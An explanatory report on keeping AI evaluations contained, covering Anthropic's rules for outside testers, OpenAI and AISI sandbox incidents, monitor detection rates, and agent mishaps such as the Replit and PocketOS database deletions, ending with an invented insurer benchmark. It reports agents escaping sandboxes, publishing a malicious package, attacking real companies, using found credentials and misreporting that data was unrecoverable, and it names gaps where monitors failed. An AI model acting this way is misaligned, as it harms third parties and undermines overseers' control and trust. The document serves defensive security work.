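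The error also occurred despite careful preparation. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, reviewed the design, but a design review cannot establish that the finished network matches the design.

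### Replicas, allow-lists and cached web access

Testers can supply much of what an agent needs from the internet without connecting it to the live web. The most thorough option is a replica, which could include a copy of a code-sharing site with invented projects and simulated maintainers who answer messages. An agent could then attempt the same fraud as in July without affecting real people.

The main drawback is that a convincing range takes a lot of work to build and may not stay useful for long. Zero Energy took five months to build, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer.

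An allow-list, which permits connections only to named sites, takes less work. It works well for a private package source but badly for a site where people download software and also talk to one another. GitHub hosts many of the tools a security tester would want, so a list of useful sites might well have included it. In that case, the July attack could still have gone ahead. The list would have to restrict actions as well as sites, for example by allowing downloads from selected projects while blocking accounts, messages and uploads.

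Cached access gives the agent stored copies of web pages and software instead of access to the live site. Staff can keep the copies recent by refreshing them before each batch of runs, but the agent cannot open a page that nobody saved. A missing page may also make a task impossible, which can lead agents to look for an unintended way to complete it. AISI has added checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

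None of these replacements is automatically secure. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes how the company built offline environments for training and evaluation, then had its strongest models attack their boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. In March, four months before its incident, AISI had introduced a benchmark for measuring sandbox escapes. Owners can use such tests to check a boundary, but they need to repeat them when a stronger model arrives.

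Some questions may still require a live connection, such as whether a model can use online services that nobody can copy convincingly. For high-risk tests of this kind, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access. The agency, which is responsible for Australia's cybersecurity guidance, also advises testers to use short-lived credentials, rehearse emergency shutdowns and not rely on prompts alone.

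Live access is also easier to supervise when there are few runs. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy would take about 185 hours in total. Staff could watch those runs in shifts, helped by an automated monitor, and keep the thousands of routine runs offline.

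## Anthropic's rules for outside testers

On 31 August 2026, about a month after it disclosed break-ins during tests built by its contractor Irregular, Anthropic published practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. The practices add more layers, and each addresses a failure that had already happened.

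### Who has to follow the rules

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices. The practices apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber-related evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents. Customers using a model such as Claude Fable 5 with its safeguards on are exempt, because live classifiers already block prohibited activity. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models after the incidents and resumed them with the practices in place. It also follows the practices internally.

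Most of the August text describes what partners "should" do, and some of it only what they should "ideally" do. Anthropic was firmer in September, when it described requirements that partners must meet before running pre-release models without cyber safeguards. It can enforce these requirements by withholding the models.

The practices did not yet fully cover partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. Anthropic was still developing companion practices for them in August. The gap matters because Mythos 5 published a malicious package during one of Irregular's tests.

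### A sealed sandbox

By default, a cyber evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only permitted outside connection is to the model's API, which the test uses to send requests to the model on its developer's servers. The API keys, the credentials for that connection, stay outside the sandbox. A tester can arrange this with a small relay program that adds the key to each request on its way out. An agent that searches its whole environment then finds no key it could steal and use to start more copies of the model.

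This practice addresses the open connection behind all four of Anthropic's incidents. Applied strictly, it would also have ruled out the package server that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet, because that server was a second way out.

A sandbox with an API connection is still not fully isolated from outside networks. Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that several security experts think the most capable models may need air-gapped testing, with no connection to outside networks. An outside tester can do that only if the developer hands over the model itself, which developers of closed models are unlikely to do. Testers who rely on an API therefore need to be careful with the connection, because the provider's own web search could give the agent internet access if they forget to turn it off.

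The default would not have prevented the UK AI Security Institute's incident in July, because the institute had deliberately chosen to allow internet access.

### Verification before every evaluation

Anthropic wants the configuration verified before each evaluation begins. Anthropic and Irregular had both believed their test environments were closed, but neither had checked. One simple method is to have the harness try several outside addresses from inside the sandbox and start the evaluation only if none responds. The harness should also confirm that the permitted connection works, because a network that is temporarily down looks the same as a sealed one.

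A connection test would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because the containers could not reach the internet directly and the agents got out by exploiting the package server. An internet check would also have missed the mistake in AISI's Zero Energy test, where models could reach internal resources beyond the intended boundary. A fuller check would also test whether the agent can reach any of the tester's own systems that should be off limits.

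An environment that passes the check at the start may not stay closed. Some of Irregular's runs lasted more than a day, and somebody could change a network setting in that time. Repeating an automated check every hour would take very little effort.

Anthropic also searched the records of its own recent evaluations. In tests that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Configuration mistakes were more common than escapes, which supports doing the easier check first.

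### The model's own attempt to get out

The next practice is to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally the whole trial runs inside a second sandbox.

This practice targets flaws that nobody knows about, such as those OpenAI's agents found in the package server. A model that is good at hacking might find them before the run. The trial must use the same model as the evaluation, because a weaker model's failure to escape is poor evidence that a stronger one would fail too.

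A clean result is also convincing only after many attempts. If 300 independent attempts produce no escape, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, since the usual 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. The overall frequency of break-ins in Anthropic's July review was one in 23,500, and ruling out that rate would take about 70,500 clean attempts. That comparison is somewhat too strict, because a model told to escape should find a way out more often than one working on an ordinary task. Anthropic advises partners to run the trial at length because an evaluation may involve hundreds or thousands of runs.

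The trial could miss an open internet connection like the one Irregular left. If testers run it on a separate, properly sealed copy of the environment, they learn nothing about the network settings of the copy used in the evaluation, so they still need the connection test. The trial would not have helped AISI either, because its agents never had to escape.

### Proof that the task can be solved

Testers should also confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. Anthropic explains that agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible, which makes them more likely to go out of scope. OpenAI's message board, where agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved, fits this explanation.

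The most convincing proof is a known solution that someone has run from start to finish in the actual environment. Producing one also makes the test's designers write down what they intend. In the Mythos 5 test, doing so might have settled whether the intended solution included publishing a package.

However, a check before the run would have missed the faults in two of Anthropic's other incidents, where the target was available at first and disappeared later.

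The requirement is also hard to meet for the most difficult tests. AISI built Zero Energy without a planted way in, so there was no intended solution to check beforehand. Excluding every such test would remove some of the best evidence about the strongest models. A tester could instead give the agent a working way to give up, but the main text of the practices does not include this measure.

### A scope written as instructions

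Every prompt should state what is in and out of scope, including targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants these boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

The difference matters when something goes wrong with the network. An instruction still applies whether the connection is open or closed. But if the claim is false, a model that reaches a real website has evidence against its prompt, and it could resolve the contradiction by concluding that the website is simulated. Anthropic thinks its own false claim may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real.

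A written scope also settles who has given permission. In replays of Claude Opus 4.7's incident, researchers asked the model whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, and it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. On its own, it questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of the replays Anthropic ran.

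AISI's incident is evidence that a scope statement is not enough if it covers targets but not permitted actions. According to OpenAI's (2026) account of incidents during outside tests, AISI's prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain how agents were allowed to use the open internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. The model also registered accounts with outside services.

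Even a complete statement can fail, because a model may reinterpret it. In one example from Anthropic's simulated tests of biased reasoning, a model argued that publishing a package to a registry did not really count as attacking the registry. A short list of permitted actions, with everything else forbidden, leaves less room for this kind of argument than a list of prohibitions.

### A monitor that can end the run

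The last practice is to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity in real time. The monitor may use fixed rules or another model, and the tester must give it the scope of the exercise. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

A hacking test permits attacks only on the assigned target, so giving the monitor the scope helps it recognize attacks on anyone else. Ending the run automatically prevents staff from letting a test continue after a correct alert, as OpenAI staff did in June.

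Anthropic set a stricter standard for itself than for its partners. Its internal classifier looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic requires partners only to raise an alert and end the exercise, so the first forbidden action might go through. That action alone could do harm, since 15 outside systems installed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour.

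### How monitors did on the past incidents

Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of its first three incidents. The tests of its existing product safeguards did not include the Opus 4.6 case, which was discovered later.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught reliably | Caught reliably | Caught reliably |
| Cyber classifiers from released models | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session |
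| Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product | Would have denied 66 per cent of actions | Would have denied 7 per cent | Would have denied 55 per cent |
| Offline monitor, which reads records afterwards | Flagged about 1 per cent of actions, so would probably have missed it | Would have flagged the incident | Flagged about 50 per cent of actions during the attack |

The top row is the most relevant to the new rules but has the least supporting detail. Anthropic reports that its new monitors catch the behaviour reliably, but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. It also built the monitors after the incidents, so the result has the same weakness as OpenAI's test of its own new monitor.

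The cyber classifiers' perfect score is little evidence that they can usefully monitor a test. All three versions Anthropic tried were triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, or fragments of text, because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would have stopped the evaluation before the model did anything wrong. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in every record, including many from before the model had reached the internet. The result is reassuring about criminal use of the released product, but Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor auto mode in cyber evaluations because they raise too many flags.

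Auto mode denies individual actions and lets the agent continue. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Anthropic expects auto mode would have stopped both. It denied few of the research model's actions, possibly because that attack looked unusually like an ordinary exercise and auto mode's instructions were to allow intended exercise activity. A monitor with a list of permitted targets could have checked each address against it.

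Ending the run at the first flag makes even a weak monitor more useful. Suppose a monitor flags 7 per cent of harmful actions, independently of one another. The chance that an attack completes 50 harmful actions without a flag is 0.93^50, or about 3 per cent. If the monitor only denies the flagged actions, the other 93 per cent go ahead. But when a flag ends the run, a false alarm also stops the tester's whole run instead of one action.

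The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning. When researchers showed it only the prompts, actions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent of actions. But without the reasoning, the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident. It caught that one only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, and it flagged nothing in the actions or results. A tester could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and act on either warning, at roughly twice the cost.

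### When internet access is still allowed

Anthropic accepts that some evaluations need internet access. In those cases, it will work with the outside tester to determine whether the tester can reliably detect and halt runs where the model goes outside its declared scope. The decision to allow access therefore depends on that ability as well as on how much realism the test needs.

By that standard, AISI's July tests would not have qualified, because they had no live monitor.

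Anthropic does not define "reliably". Staff could measure it by planting forbidden actions in a sealed copy of the test and recording how many the monitor stops, and how quickly. If the monitor stops 95 per cent, about one violation in 20 would still reach the real internet in the actual test. That might be acceptable for a test with a handful of supervised runs but not for one with thousands.

Monitoring is also harder once internet access is allowed, because a connection alone is no longer a warning sign. This makes a precise list of permitted actions more important.

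### Who checks compliance

The main text of the practices does not name anyone to check that partners comply. A partner could simply report that it had verified its sandbox, as Anthropic and Irregular might have done in good faith before their incidents.

Outsiders have also had trouble finding out what happened. In early August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the contractor had declined to say whether the problem had affected clients beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google confirmed its own case in September.

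Experts quoted in *The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk* called for independent auditors to inspect test environments before models run in them. An auditor could have found Irregular's open network with a connection test, but probably would not have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server.

Developers could also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all leading developers to do this. The evaluators would examine serious incidents and the companies' operational and safeguard practices. Under the letter's conditions, no AI developer could own or govern the evaluator, have significant other business with it, or make its payment depend on the findings. Such an evaluator could check whether a developer enforces its own rules on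 contractors, but would need the contractors' cooperation to inspect their networks.

Even fairly informal evidence would be an improvement. Before giving a partner access to the model, Anthropic could ask for the record of the connection test, a completed reference solution, the exact prompt and the result of a monitoring drill.

### What a small evaluator can afford

The practices vary greatly in the resources they need. A scope statement and a connection test need almost none. AISI's sandboxing toolkit is free, but someone still has to configure it correctly. The escape trials need computing power and close human supervision, and long trials would be hard to fit into the two or three days Irregular typically has for a round of tests.

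Monitoring is likely to be the largest continuing expense. OpenAI estimates a 20 per cent overhead for its own monitoring, although the cost varies substantially between workloads. At that rate, an evaluator spending $100,000 to run a model would spend another $20,000 to monitor it. A small organisation might pay proportionally more, because building a monitor costs about the same however many runs it covers. A fixed rule that ends the run on any forbidden connection is far cheaper than a second model reading every step, and the practices permit either. Because the monitor ends the run itself, the evaluator does not need staff awake throughout a 34-hour test.

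Developers could take on some of the work. Every request to the model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer could run a monitor there and stop the model when it goes out of scope. The developer would need the evaluator's scope statement and would see the test as it happened. Some evaluators may object, since a developer that knows a test in detail could train its next model to do well on it.

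The burden should also depend on what the evaluator can access. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, developed a matrix relating types of access to types of risk. It drew on workshops and review that finished before the summer's incidents. Anthropic's rules already make one such distinction by exempting users of safeguarded models. Finer distinctions could spare a two-person team running a question-and-answer test from requirements designed for tests of autonomous hacking.

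### Comparable rules since August

Other developers have taken similar steps, mostly in their own environments. In October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. OpenAI has also built offline environments for its own evaluations.

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, handles their requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping a test. It also planned to bring together other developers, independent evaluators and national AI institutes within weeks. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to have published a list of requirements comparable to Anthropic's by early December.

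A shared rulebook would make sense because the same contractor may work for several developers, and meeting four different sets of rules would be wasteful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would be the natural host. But as of 10 September, the Forum's *Publications* page listed no guidance on containing outside evaluations. The closest entries, a June brief on security for AI agents and a 2025 report on third-party assessments, came out before the incidents, and the Forum does not appear to have published such guidance since. Irregular is preparing a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI plans to contribute.

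Governments have produced more guidance, all of it voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, three US agencies responsible for standards and security, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Several, including technical controls and monitoring, overlap with Anthropic's rules. The agencies go further on what happens after a failure, asking organisations to verify and strengthen containment before resuming, coordinate with affected parties and notify the government. They also call for validating the monitors, which would address the lack of published error rates for Anthropic's.

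The US guidance's broad definition of an incident covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits on the task. An agent's attack on a third party could therefore count as an incident even if the tester had not written a scope statement.

Australia's *Securing AI testing environments* is the closest government counterpart to Anthropic's rules. It covers tests where agents have tools, credentials or network access, or where testers have reduced the safeguards. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, and its listed audiences include small and medium businesses. It does not cover the security of production environments where agents operate, so a tester whose agents are meant to work on a live system would also need other guidance.

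UK AISI's changes to its own tests address many of the same issues as Anthropic's practices. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) invites developers to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but the institute is not seeking to impose requirements. International guidance is less developed. NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, completed its first best-practice document in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but that document does not cover tests of agents.

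The White House and several leading developers also released a joint commitment in October, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. OpenAI goes further in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, urging governments to require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. The proposal does not name outside evaluators as a separate group, so a law based on it would need to specify whether a contractor like Irregular counts as a user.

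## Running a benchmark on a company's own data and systems

Companies that do not develop AI also test it, usually to decide whether an agent is good enough to do some of their work. They rarely run hacking exercises, but they often want to test on their own customer records, because those resemble the data the agent would handle. If something goes wrong, the company and its customers are the most likely to be harmed. In two earlier cases, only one of which involved AI, a trial or test environment gave access to systems that nobody had meant to include.

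### The Replit trial

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from written instructions. He was building an app for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze on changes, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

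According to SaaStr's account, the agent had direct access to the live data during development because Replit used a single database for both development and the published app. SaaStr had assumed that the databases were separate. It had also warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes, but no technical control enforced the freeze.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried the rollback function anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent had also said that it panicked when its queries returned nothing. That explanation is no more reliable than its advice about recovery, so the reason for the deletion remains uncertain. The deletion was possible because the agent had access to the production database.

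Within days, Replit announced that it would separate development databases from production ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only replica. Structural changes the agent makes in development, such as deleting a column, can still reach the live database when the user publishes a new version, but Replit flags the ones that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. For most apps the agent can still read live customer data, so the redesign protects against deletion more than disclosure.

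Separating test and live databases is not enough if the agent can find credentials for the live one. In late April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. When it had a problem with its credentials, it found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database and its backups. The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026).

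The database was on Railway, a cloud platform. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that the credential gave access to everything in the customer's account, although narrower ones were available. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion like this one, but the programming interface the agent used deleted the data immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. PocketOS blamed these surrounding systems more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A better-behaved model might have stopped and asked for help, but a narrower credential would have protected the database whatever the model did.

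### Microsoft's old test account

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected an attack on its corporate systems by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers had entered in late November 2023 through an old account in a test tenant, a separate set of accounts and applications that Microsoft did not use for production. From there they reached corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and cybersecurity and legal staff (Microsoft, 2024).

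The test account had no multifactor authentication, so a password alone was enough to sign in. An old test application still had elevated access to the corporate environment. In its guidance for other organisations, Microsoft said its current policies would have required multifactor authentication if the same team had set up the tenant that January. Those policies apparently had never covered the old tenant.

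After the breach was discovered, the attackers used information from the stolen email to gain or attempt further access, and by March they had reached some source code and internal systems. Microsoft found no evidence that they had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts.

Microsoft then removed 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications, according to its September progress report, *Securing our future* (2024). New test tenants now start with secure settings and have strict limits on their lifetime. *Securing our future* (2026), the July edition, reports that the company has removed 1.4 million unused applications and isolated 98.7 per cent of credentials across internal boundaries. The remaining 1.3 per cent still matters, because the attackers in 2023 got in through one account and one application.

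SaaStr lost data during its trial, whereas Microsoft was harmed through a test account long after anyone needed it. A benchmark on company systems therefore needs an end date and someone responsible for dismantling it.

### An invented example: 2,000 runs at an insurer

In this invented example, an insurer wants to know whether an AI agent can handle home-insurance claims. The agent reads a claim and the customer's policy, recommends a payment and drafts a letter. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a claim that staff have already settled. The agent's answers may vary, so it attempts each task four times, for a total of 2,000 runs.

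Suppose also that the agent has the same access as a human claims handler, and that in 0.1 per cent of runs it makes an unintended write, such as changing a customer's address. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one unintended write is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^2,000 ≈ 0.86,

or about 86 per cent, and the average number is two. The test would probably alter real records even though 99.9 per cent of its runs were harmless.

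Real runs would not be fully independent, since four attempts at the same task are likely to go wrong in similar ways. In the extreme case, a faulty task causes a write on all four attempts and every other task causes none. The chance of any write then falls to 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent, but each faulty task causes four writes, so the average number of writes is still two.

Giving the agent a read-only account is far easier than finding a sufficiently reliable agent. The agent would probably still attempt a write or two, but the database would refuse them, and the insurer would learn about the fault without harming its customers. With write access, the agent would have to make a write in fewer than about one in 200,000 runs to keep the chance of any write in 2,000 independent runs below 1 per cent. Confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 600,000 runs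 without a single write.

### The change record

Before the test, the insurer's team writes a change record, which might look like this.

| Step | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Measure how often the agent's recommended payment matches the one staff made. The head of claims owns the test and accepts its risk |
| Configuration | One named model version, a fixed prompt and a fixed set of tools. Any change needs a new decision |
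| Data | Copies of 500 settled claims in a separate database, with identifying details replaced |
| Outside models | The agent's model provider receives the masked files. The grading model receives only the draft letters |
| Credentials | A new account that can only read the test database and expires after 12 hours |
| Side effects | Stand-ins replace the tools for email, payments and updating records |
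| Limits | $1,500 in total, $3 for any one run and 50 database queries a minute |
| Stop conditions | Any attempt to connect outside the approved list, any real customer's details in an output, or the total spending limit. Anyone on the team may stop the test, but only the owner may restart it |
| Rollback | The team restores the test database from a backup once before the first run |
| Clean-up and review | Within a week, the team closes the account, reads every flagged run and 100 others, and deletes the data |

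### Real, masked or synthetic records

The owner should first ask whether the test needs real records. Invented claims do not expose any customer, but they may be tidier than real ones and make the agent look better than it is. Singapore's AI safety institute warns in its July 2026 guide, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, that representative test data is harder to create than it looks. It suggests starting with good examples, generating variations, and checking the variations with experts and against real user logs. For the insurer, synthetic claims would be most useful where it has few real ones, such as cases of proven fraud.

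Masking keeps more of the original detail. The team replaces names, addresses and account numbers with consistent substitutes, so that the agent can still match a letter to a policy. Free text is harder to mask because a handler's note may mention a neighbour's name or a customer's illness. If automatic masking missed something in 1 per cent of the files, five of the 500 files would still contain personal details, and the agent would read them in 20 runs. One person spending three minutes on each file could check all 500 in 25 hours. The details of an unusual fire might identify a household even without a name, so the insurer should still treat the masked files as confidential after this check.

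If an outside company hosts the agent's model, that company receives everything the agent reads. If another model grades the results, a second company may receive it too. Because an agent's outputs vary, Microsoft's guidance on testing AI systems recommends such automated scoring, along with human review for sensitive tasks. Singapore AISI warns that grading models can be inconsistent and may share the biases of the system they judge.

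The insurer can avoid much of this disclosure by using ordinary code on its own machines to compare the recommended payment with the one staff made. Only the letters then need a grading model. For both outside models, the owner should find out how long the provider keeps the data and whether it may use the data for training.

### Credentials and side effects

A read-only account protects the insurer only if the agent cannot find a more powerful one. PocketOS's agent was supposed to work in staging, but a forgotten credential gave it access to production. The insurer's team should therefore search the test machine for stored passwords and keys before the first run.

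Giving keys short lifetimes limits the harm from any that the search misses, including later harm from human attackers. In October 2026, an intruder at the hosting company Railway decrypted customers' stored variables, settings that often include passwords and keys. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (2026), the intrusion affected at most about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85 per cent. A test key that had expired after 12 hours would have been useless to the intruder.

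The agent could also do harm through its email and payment tools, without writing to the database. It processes each claim four times, so it could pay the same customer four times if the payment tool is working. Staff might recover the money, but they could not unsend an email that wrongly refused a claim.

A stand-in accepts the agent's request, records it and returns the kind of reply the real service would give. The team can then count how many wrong payments the agent would have made. Singapore AISI recommends reproducing a system's connections to outside tools faithfully, while isolating the test enough to avoid unexpected effects on live services. Microsoft also advises simulating tool failures, which the insurer should do in its first few runs. The insurer should avoid stand-ins that return nothing, since these could lead the agent to look for another way to complete the task.

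### Limits, stopping and repair

Agents can also run up large bills. Three and a half days into building his app on Replit, Lemkin found $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan. He said he didn't mind, but an unattended benchmark could spend as much without anyone deciding it was worthwhile. If a normal run at the insurer costs 50 cents including grading, the whole test should cost about $1,000. The $1,500 limit leaves some room for slow runs, and the $3 limit ends any run where the agent gets stuck in a loop.

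The rate limit matters most if the test uses the same database as staff. With 15 lookups in each run, the benchmark makes 30,000 queries, which take ten hours at 50 a minute. Without a limit, the agents might send them all within minutes and slow down the system for claims handlers.

The stop conditions have to work without the agent's cooperation. Lemkin repeatedly warned Replit's agent, but nothing technical enforced his warnings. Database permissions, network rules and billing limits can block an agent whether or not it cooperates, and the harness can end the run when one of them does. The team should stop one run on purpose to confirm that it can, but this benchmark does not need a kill switch as elaborate as the one OpenAI is building.

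The team should watch the first 20 runs before it launches the rest. Singapore AISI also recommends starting with a small sample. Twenty runs have an 88 per cent chance of exposing a fault that affects 1 run in 10, but only a 2 per cent chance of exposing one that affects 1 in 1,000. The trial can therefore catch a broken tool or an incorrect prompt, but the team still needs the read-only account to protect against rarer faults.

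To prepare for rollback, the insurer should restore the test database once before the run to confirm that the backup works and to measure how long recovery takes. It should not rely on the agent's word about what staff can recover. Replit's agent was wrong about that, and after PocketOS's deletion the backups appeared to be gone. The backup should also be stored where the agent's account cannot reach it. If the test used a live system, the team would need the same proof for that system.

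The review should include runs that scored well, because an agent could easily cheat on this benchmark. Each task comes from a settled claim, so the amount staff paid may still appear in an old letter or note. An agent that copied that amount would get a perfect score without assessing the claim. The team should remove such answers before the runs and check the successful runs for any it missed.

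### The published controls

The insurer can base most of this record on security controls it may already follow. ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is an international standard for managing information security, and its Annex A lists controls that an organisation selects according to its risks. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to.

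| Control | What it requires | Steps in the insurer's record |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 8.31, separation of environments | Separate and secure the development, test and production environments | Data, credentials, side effects |
| ISO 8.32, change management | Put changes to information systems through set procedures | Purpose and owner, configuration, rollback |
| ISO 8.33, test information | Select, protect and manage the information used in tests | Data, outside models, clean-up |
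| ISO 8.34, audit testing | Plan tests of operational systems and agree them with management | Owner, credentials, limits |
| NIST CM-3, configuration change control | Decide which types of change need control, then review, approve, record and monitor them | The whole record, and the choice of which tests need one |
| NIST CM-4, impact analyses | Analyse the effects on security and privacy before making a change | Data, outside models, side effects |
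| NIST CA-8, penetration testing | Run attack tests on chosen systems at a chosen frequency | Only if the test includes attacks |

To run this benchmark, the insurer must create an account, copy customer data and open a connection to an outside model. These are ordinary changes to its systems, so ISO 8.32 and CM-3 apply. Microsoft's guidance also connects testing with change management, but it calls testing an essential check on a change, whereas the insurer's record deals with harm that the testing itself could do.

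The last ISO control's full title is "Protection of information systems during audit testing", according to The Aerospace Corporation's *A.8.34*. AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.8.34* quotes the control as covering audit tests and "other assurance activities" that assess operational systems. A strict reader might exclude a claims benchmark because it assesses the agent rather than the database the agent reads. But the benchmark poses much the same danger to the database as an audit test, and the control's detailed guidance fits it well.

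According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.34*, managers should agree in advance which systems and data testers may access, and that access should normally be read-only. If a test needs more than that, an experienced administrator should run it for the tester. An insurer could adapt this rule for an agent that needs to change live records by having the agent propose each change and a qualified employee decide whether to make it.

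CA-8 would apply if the insurer also attacked its agent, for example by hiding hostile instructions in a claim document. The insurer could run this attack against the masked copy, since an attack test on a live system needs stricter rules.

### NIST's guidance on AI evaluation

NIST has said less about test environments in its AI-specific guidance. The most relevant document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March 2026. NAAIMES lists the draft as one of several sources of further detail on testing agents, including how to configure a sandbox.

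Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices are voluntary. NIST presents them as a way to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible, but a benchmark with all three qualities could still change a customer's address. The insurer would therefore need to use the draft together with the older security controls.

NIST also launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026, a voluntary programme that tests models in an isolated testbed on data they have not seen. Defense One (2026) reported that the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme may help a company choose a model, but it cannot show how an agent would behave with that company's records and tools.

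### Which tests need approval

A ten-part record would be excessive for many tests. If developers had to wait a week for permission to try a new prompt on a few invented claims, they would soon start testing without telling anyone. CM-3 allows a lighter approach, because the organisation decides which types of change to control. Singapore AISI suggests matching the amount of testing to the likelihood and impact of each failure, and the insurer can use the same two factors to decide how much approval a test needs.

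Some tests need no approval. The insurer might let any employee run a benchmark that uses public or invented data, gives the model no access to company systems and stays under a small spending limit. One example is a set of 200 invented questions about what a policy covers. The worst likely outcome is a misleading score or a few hours of wasted work.

A standing approval suits tests that the company repeats. IT departments often approve low-risk, routine changes in advance, and the insurer can do the same for a benchmark. The first claims test needs its own approval. If it goes well, the head of claims can approve the same configuration for six months, with the same masked data, stand-ins and short-lived accounts. The team then only has to log each repeat. The approval lapses early if somebody changes the model, adds a tool or uses a new kind of data, or if a run triggers a stop condition.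 To reuse the masked data set, the insurer has to keep it between tests, with its own access rules and deletion date, instead of deleting it after a week.

A test needs its own approval if it uses unmasked customer data, can write to a live system, or sends real messages or payments. Microsoft's guidance recommends evaluating AI systems both before deployment and in production, with a mix of real and synthetic data. Testing in production is sensible because a copy can differ from the live system in ways nobody noticed. The insurer could let the agent read new claims as they arrive while staff make every decision without seeing its recommendations. The agent still couldn't change anything, but it would read current customers' files, so the owner should approve this step separately.

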